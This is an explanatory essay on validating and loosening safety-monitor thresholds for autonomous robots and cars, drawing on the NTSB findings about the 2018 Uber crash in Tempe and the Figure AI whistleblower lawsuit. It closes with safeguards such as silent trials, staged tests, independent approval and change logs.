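A simple formula shows how much a clean record proves. If a monitor misses a share p of dangers, the chance that it misses none in n independent dangerous episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives:

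95 percent upper limit on the miss rate ≈ 3 / n

If a monitor has missed nothing in 300 dangerous episodes, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is still about 1 in 100. To claim a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, the maker needs about 30,000 dangerous episodes without a miss. The fleet meets a dangerous episode about every two and a half days, so this would take more than 200 years.

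Companies can easily use the wrong n when they calculate an upper limit on misses. In 100 days, the fleet clears 20,000 tables, but only about 40 of them are out of domain. Dividing 3 by 20,000 gives a limit of about 1 miss per 6,700 tables, while dividing 3 by 40 gives a limit of 7.5 percent of out-of-domain tables. Both limits are correct, but the first is low mostly because unfamiliar objects are rare, and it would hardly change if the monitor got much worse.

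The formula also assumes that the maker notices every miss. If the maker hears only about breakages, and one miss in ten causes a breakage, then 300 dangerous episodes without a breakage put an upper bound of 10 percent on the miss rate, instead of 1 percent. The maker has to restart the count after any software change that could affect the monitor's scores.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the car's software did. Lidar, in the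 table below, is a sensor that measures distances with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar detected her as an unknown object, and the system predicted that she would stay where she was |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched several times between vehicle and unknown object |
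| 2.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It recognized that she was in the car's path and that steering around her was no longer possible |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator took the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. It had detected her early enough to stop, but the system discarded its record of her earlier movements each time it reclassified her, so it kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the next lane. Uber's engineers also hadn't designed the system to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber used motorized dummies to train its operators for such crossings, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

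The system waited one second before acting on the emergency it had recognized. This wait, which Uber called "action suppression", applied whenever avoiding a crash would take harder braking, or a more sudden increase in braking, than set limits allowed. During that second, the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber told the NTSB that it added the wait because false alarms could make the car perform unnecessary extreme maneuvers.

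If the hazard was still there after one second, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the crash. If a crash was unavoidable, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually.

The one-second wait probably made only a small difference to Herzberg by itself, but it did harm in combination with the limits on braking. When the wait began, the car was going 43 miles per hour and was about 22 meters from her. A rough calculation suggests that if the car had started braking at once, but increased its braking only as quickly as Uber then allowed, it would still have hit her at about 35 miles per hour. If it had also increased its braking as quickly as Uber allowed after the crash, it would have hit her at about 23 miles per hour, with roughly a third of the energy of the actual collision.

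Sounding the alert when the wait began would probably not have saved Herzberg either. The operator looked up about one second before impact and managed only to start steering. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see her and respond.

### The other protections Uber removed

The Volvo that Uber had modified came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. This was to prevent conflicts between the two systems, not to avoid false alarms. Their radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands.

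Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of how Herzberg might have walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. These results may be optimistic, because Volvo assumed ideal sensors and the car was travelling at about the top speed at which the system was meant to handle pedestrians. But when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

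Uber also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one in the autumn of 2017. Previously, one person had watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver. It told investigators that the change allowed it to run more test cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people (Fortune, 2019).

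The remaining operator got little supervision. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. In the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times. A camera recorded this, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. Even their infrequent checks had found 18 operators using phones between April 2017 and February 2018, so Uber should have known that its last safeguard was unreliable.

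Each of these decisions could seem acceptable if the other protections worked. The wait made sense if an alert operator was ready to brake, and having a single operator was less risky if the car could brake for pedestrians by itself. The NTSB accepts that briefly suppressing a response may be technically reasonable in a system under development, where false alarms are likely. It criticizes Uber for relying on the operator while removing the other protections.

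The agency named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to address their complacency as contributing factors. The crash is good evidence that loosening can remove several protections at once, but weaker evidence about commercial pressure, because only the crew reduction was explicitly meant to let Uber run more cars. The wait was meant to prevent dangerous maneuvers, and the Volvo system was off because of technical problems, although a company with more time might have solved them first. Uber solved them by December 2018, nine months after the crash, by changing its radars' frequency and working out with Volvo which system should control the brakes.

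The crash also shows that a long record can mislead. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and no test car hit a pedestrian in any of the 37 earlier autonomous-mode crashes and incidents in the company's records, which cover all its test sites. Even if every trip on the route had been autonomous, we could conclude only that the rate of such collisions was below about 1 in 17,000 trips (3/50,000, the 95% upper bound). We could infer almost nothing from that about how the car responded to someone crossing outside a crosswalk at night, because nobody had counted how often that happened.

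### The lawsuit against Figure AI

The closest recent case involving robots is a lawsuit against Figure AI, a company that makes humanoid robots and wants to sell them for home use. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he claims that the company dismissed several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to get a robot to market quickly, then fired him days after he raised safety concerns.

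Mike Kalil's *'Skull-Cracking Force'* (2025), a blog post that quotes the complaint, lists Gruendel's main allegations against Figure. Gruendel alleges that in impact tests, one robot model produced more than 20 times the force at which people feel pain, enough to fracture an adult's skull, and that a malfunctioning robot hit a steel refrigerator and narrowly missed an employee. Gruendel also alleges that Figure dropped plans to certify its emergency stop, removed a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked, and showed investors a detailed safety plan that it cut back after they invested. Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* reports that Gruendel believes cutting back the plan could have misled investors.

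Figure rejects the claims. Gizmodo quotes a company spokesperson as saying that Gruendel was "terminated for poor performance" and that the company will discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Gruendel says he had received a raise and a good review weeks earlier, and that Figure told him it was firing him because of a change in business direction. Figure had not filed a response when Kalil wrote. Outsiders can't judge Gruendel's allegations until a court has examined the evidence.

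Even if all of Gruendel's allegations were true, they would not show that Figure raised a monitor's threshold. The table separates what investigators established about Uber from what Gruendel claims about Figure.

| Change | Reason given | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's one-second wait | Preventing extreme maneuvers after false alarms | Established by NTSB |
| Uber's use of one operator instead of two | Running more test cars, with a simpler tablet | Established by NTSB |
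| Uber's shutdown of Volvo's braking system | Radar interference and conflicting brake commands | Established by NTSB |
| Figure's dropped emergency-stop certification | Part of what Gruendel calls a rush to market | Alleged, denied by Figure |
| Figure's removal of a physical safety feature | Appearance | Alleged, denied by Figure |

None of these is a documented case of a company raising an alarm threshold to save money. The cost of false stops gives companies a clear incentive to do so, but that doesn't show that any particular company has. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that it rarely happens, because a threshold change is much easier to hide than a missing crew member.

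### The case for loosening

A company can make a serious argument for fewer stops. Needless stops can hurt people, for example when a car brakes suddenly in traffic or a robot halts while holding a pan over a lit stove. The company set the first threshold by cautious guess, before it had any records, so the threshold is probably too low in some cases. And if stops make the robot too expensive or annoying to use, people will do without it and lose whatever safety it would have brought them. A safety team that refuses every change may therefore cause more harm than it prevents.

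The danger of needless stops can change the best threshold. If one false stop in 1,000 causes $5,000 of harm, the average cost of a false stop rises from $2 to $7. At a base rate of 0.2 percent, the high threshold then costs about $74 a day and the middle one about $90, so the maker should choose the high one. The middle threshold was cheaper at $2 per false stop, but the high one becomes cheaper once a false stop costs more than about $5.

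Evidence of such harm is harder to find in Uber's records. In 25 of its 37 earlier incidents, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Needless braking could explain this, but so could time spent stopped in traffic. The NTSB doesn't say how many of the collisions followed a false alarm. After the crash, Uber shortened the one-second wait in stages, checking the effects, and then removed it. The company reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms. But it was then testing at no more than 25 miles per hour on a one-mile loop, so the result may not hold at 45.

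A company that blames false stops for accidents should be able to show it, because false stops are common. The table-clearing fleet makes ten a day, or 3,000 in 300 days. If none of those causes harm, the company can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of harm is below 1 in 1,000. The fleet would meet only about 120 out-of-domain episodes in the same period. A company without evidence that its stops are dangerous probably hasn't looked, and it should look before it raises the threshold. It may also find that a safer way of stopping, such as setting the pan down first, solves the problem.

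The claim that early settings are guesses is also correct. Anyone who advises a maker to start with a low threshold must accept that the maker may raise it later, or every cautious guess becomes permanent. But a threshold that is too low overall could still be too high for some dangers. The maker's records will contain mostly false stops, so it has to look for misses to correct the guess properly.

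The argument about affordability depends on what the robot replaces. A driverless car that crashes less often than human drivers could save lives if it is cheap enough to use widely. A robot that clears tables mostly replaces a person carrying plates, and that work is already fairly safe. Uber's test cars weren't protecting anyone in March 2018, since the company had stopped carrying passengers in them the previous November. Any benefits lay in the future, but people near the road bore the risk without having agreed to it.

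Loosening thresholds can also be a bad way to save money. Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash and didn't resume for nine months. It closed its Tempe operation, which had employed 254 vehicle operators, and went back to two people in each car. The affordability argument for loosening is strongest when a company has already tried building a better detector or validating more objects, since these reduce false stops without adding misses.

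### Safeguards on threshold changes

The most useful safeguard is a trial in silent mode, in which the maker keeps the old threshold in control and records what the new one would have done. After 100 days of testing the high threshold this way, the records will contain about 800 false stops that it would have avoided and about eight true ones that it would have missed. A reviewer can find those eight by checking pictures of all 800 or so stops. The maker then learns how many more dangers the high threshold would miss, without exposing anyone to them.

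A silent trial works less well for a monitor that predicts failure, because the robot stops before anyone can see whether it would have failed. A silent trial also can't reveal dangers that both thresholds miss. The maker can test for those by staging dangerous episodes. Placing a glass on the table 300 times takes ten hours at two minutes each, while the fleet would need about two years to meet 300 out-of-domain objects by chance. Staged tests cover only the dangers that somebody thought of, so the maker should also ask its operators what dangers they see. Uber's operators, for example, could have told its engineers about pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks.

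The maker should decide what counts as passing before it sees the results. Suppose a monitor misses 1 danger in 100 and the maker wants to show that it misses fewer. The monitor has only about a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 staged dangers without a miss. But if the maker explains away each failure, makes a small change that doesn't help and starts again, the chance of at least one clean run in ten attempts is about 40 percent. The test plan therefore has to limit the number of attempts as well as the number of misses, and the maker should report the failed attempts too.

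Someone other than the person responsible for reducing stops should approve a looser threshold. At the time of the Tempe crash, Uber's self-driving unit had no separate safety division, and its head of operations also did the work of a safety manager, so one person was responsible for both running the cars and judging whether they were safe to run. Uber later created a safety department and made its operational safety team independent of the teams that developed and tested the system.

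Formal independence isn't enough if executives can overrule or dismiss the person who says no. Gruendel alleged that Figure removed a safety feature without its safety staff's approval, according to the law firm DDG's summary of the complaint. If that is true, having a head of safety did not affect the decision. A safety team can also be too strict, because it gets the blame for accidents but not for needless stops. It should have to publish its estimates of both kinds of error.

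A change log should record the old and new settings, the reason for the change, the evidence for it and who approved it. A software update can also loosen the monitor by lowering every score, even if the threshold stays the same. So the maker should run each new version on the same recorded episodes and log how many dangers it detects and how many false alarms it raises.

Such a log would help if someone gets hurt. Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home*, an article by a product-liability lawyer, asks what counts as the "design" of a robot whose behaviour changes after purchase. A log would at least show which software and threshold the robot was using on the day of the injury. The log could also become evidence against the company, which gives it a reason not to keep one.

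Incident reports give the maker more events to count. If near misses are ten times as common as injuries and increase in proportion to them, the maker can detect a worsening trend about ten times sooner. After the Tempe crash, Uber let any employee report a safety concern and ask for testing to stop. Gruendel alleges that Figure had no formal system for tracking incidents and near misses. But voluntary reports can't replace measurement. No colleague ever reported the Tempe operator, although a camera recorded her every time she looked down.

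Regulators could require some of these safeguards. When the NTSB investigated the crash, companies could submit a safety self-assessment to NHTSA, the US road safety agency, but didn't have to, and NHTSA didn't have to approve it. The NTSB recommended making these reports mandatory and having NHTSA evaluate them. The lawyer writing in Mondaq sees no coherent US regulatory framework for humanoid robots in homes. Much therefore currently depends on each company's own rules.

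Pay and targets can undo all of this if they depend only on the number of stops. Suppose a customer's contract allows three stops a day across the table-clearing fleet. At the middle threshold, the fleet makes about ten. Switching to the high threshold cuts that to between two and three, which meets the target immediately but triples the misses. Building a better detector might take a year, so a manager whose bonus depends on the target would probably change the threshold instead.

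A better target would charge the manager $2 for each false stop and $500 for each miss. The switch would then cost $24 a day instead of appearing to save $16. Actual misses are too rare to use for a quarterly bonus, so the company should estimate them from staged tests and reviewed samples. Uber gave the Tempe operator a performance award for the last quarter of 2017 based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which measured whether she was watching the road.
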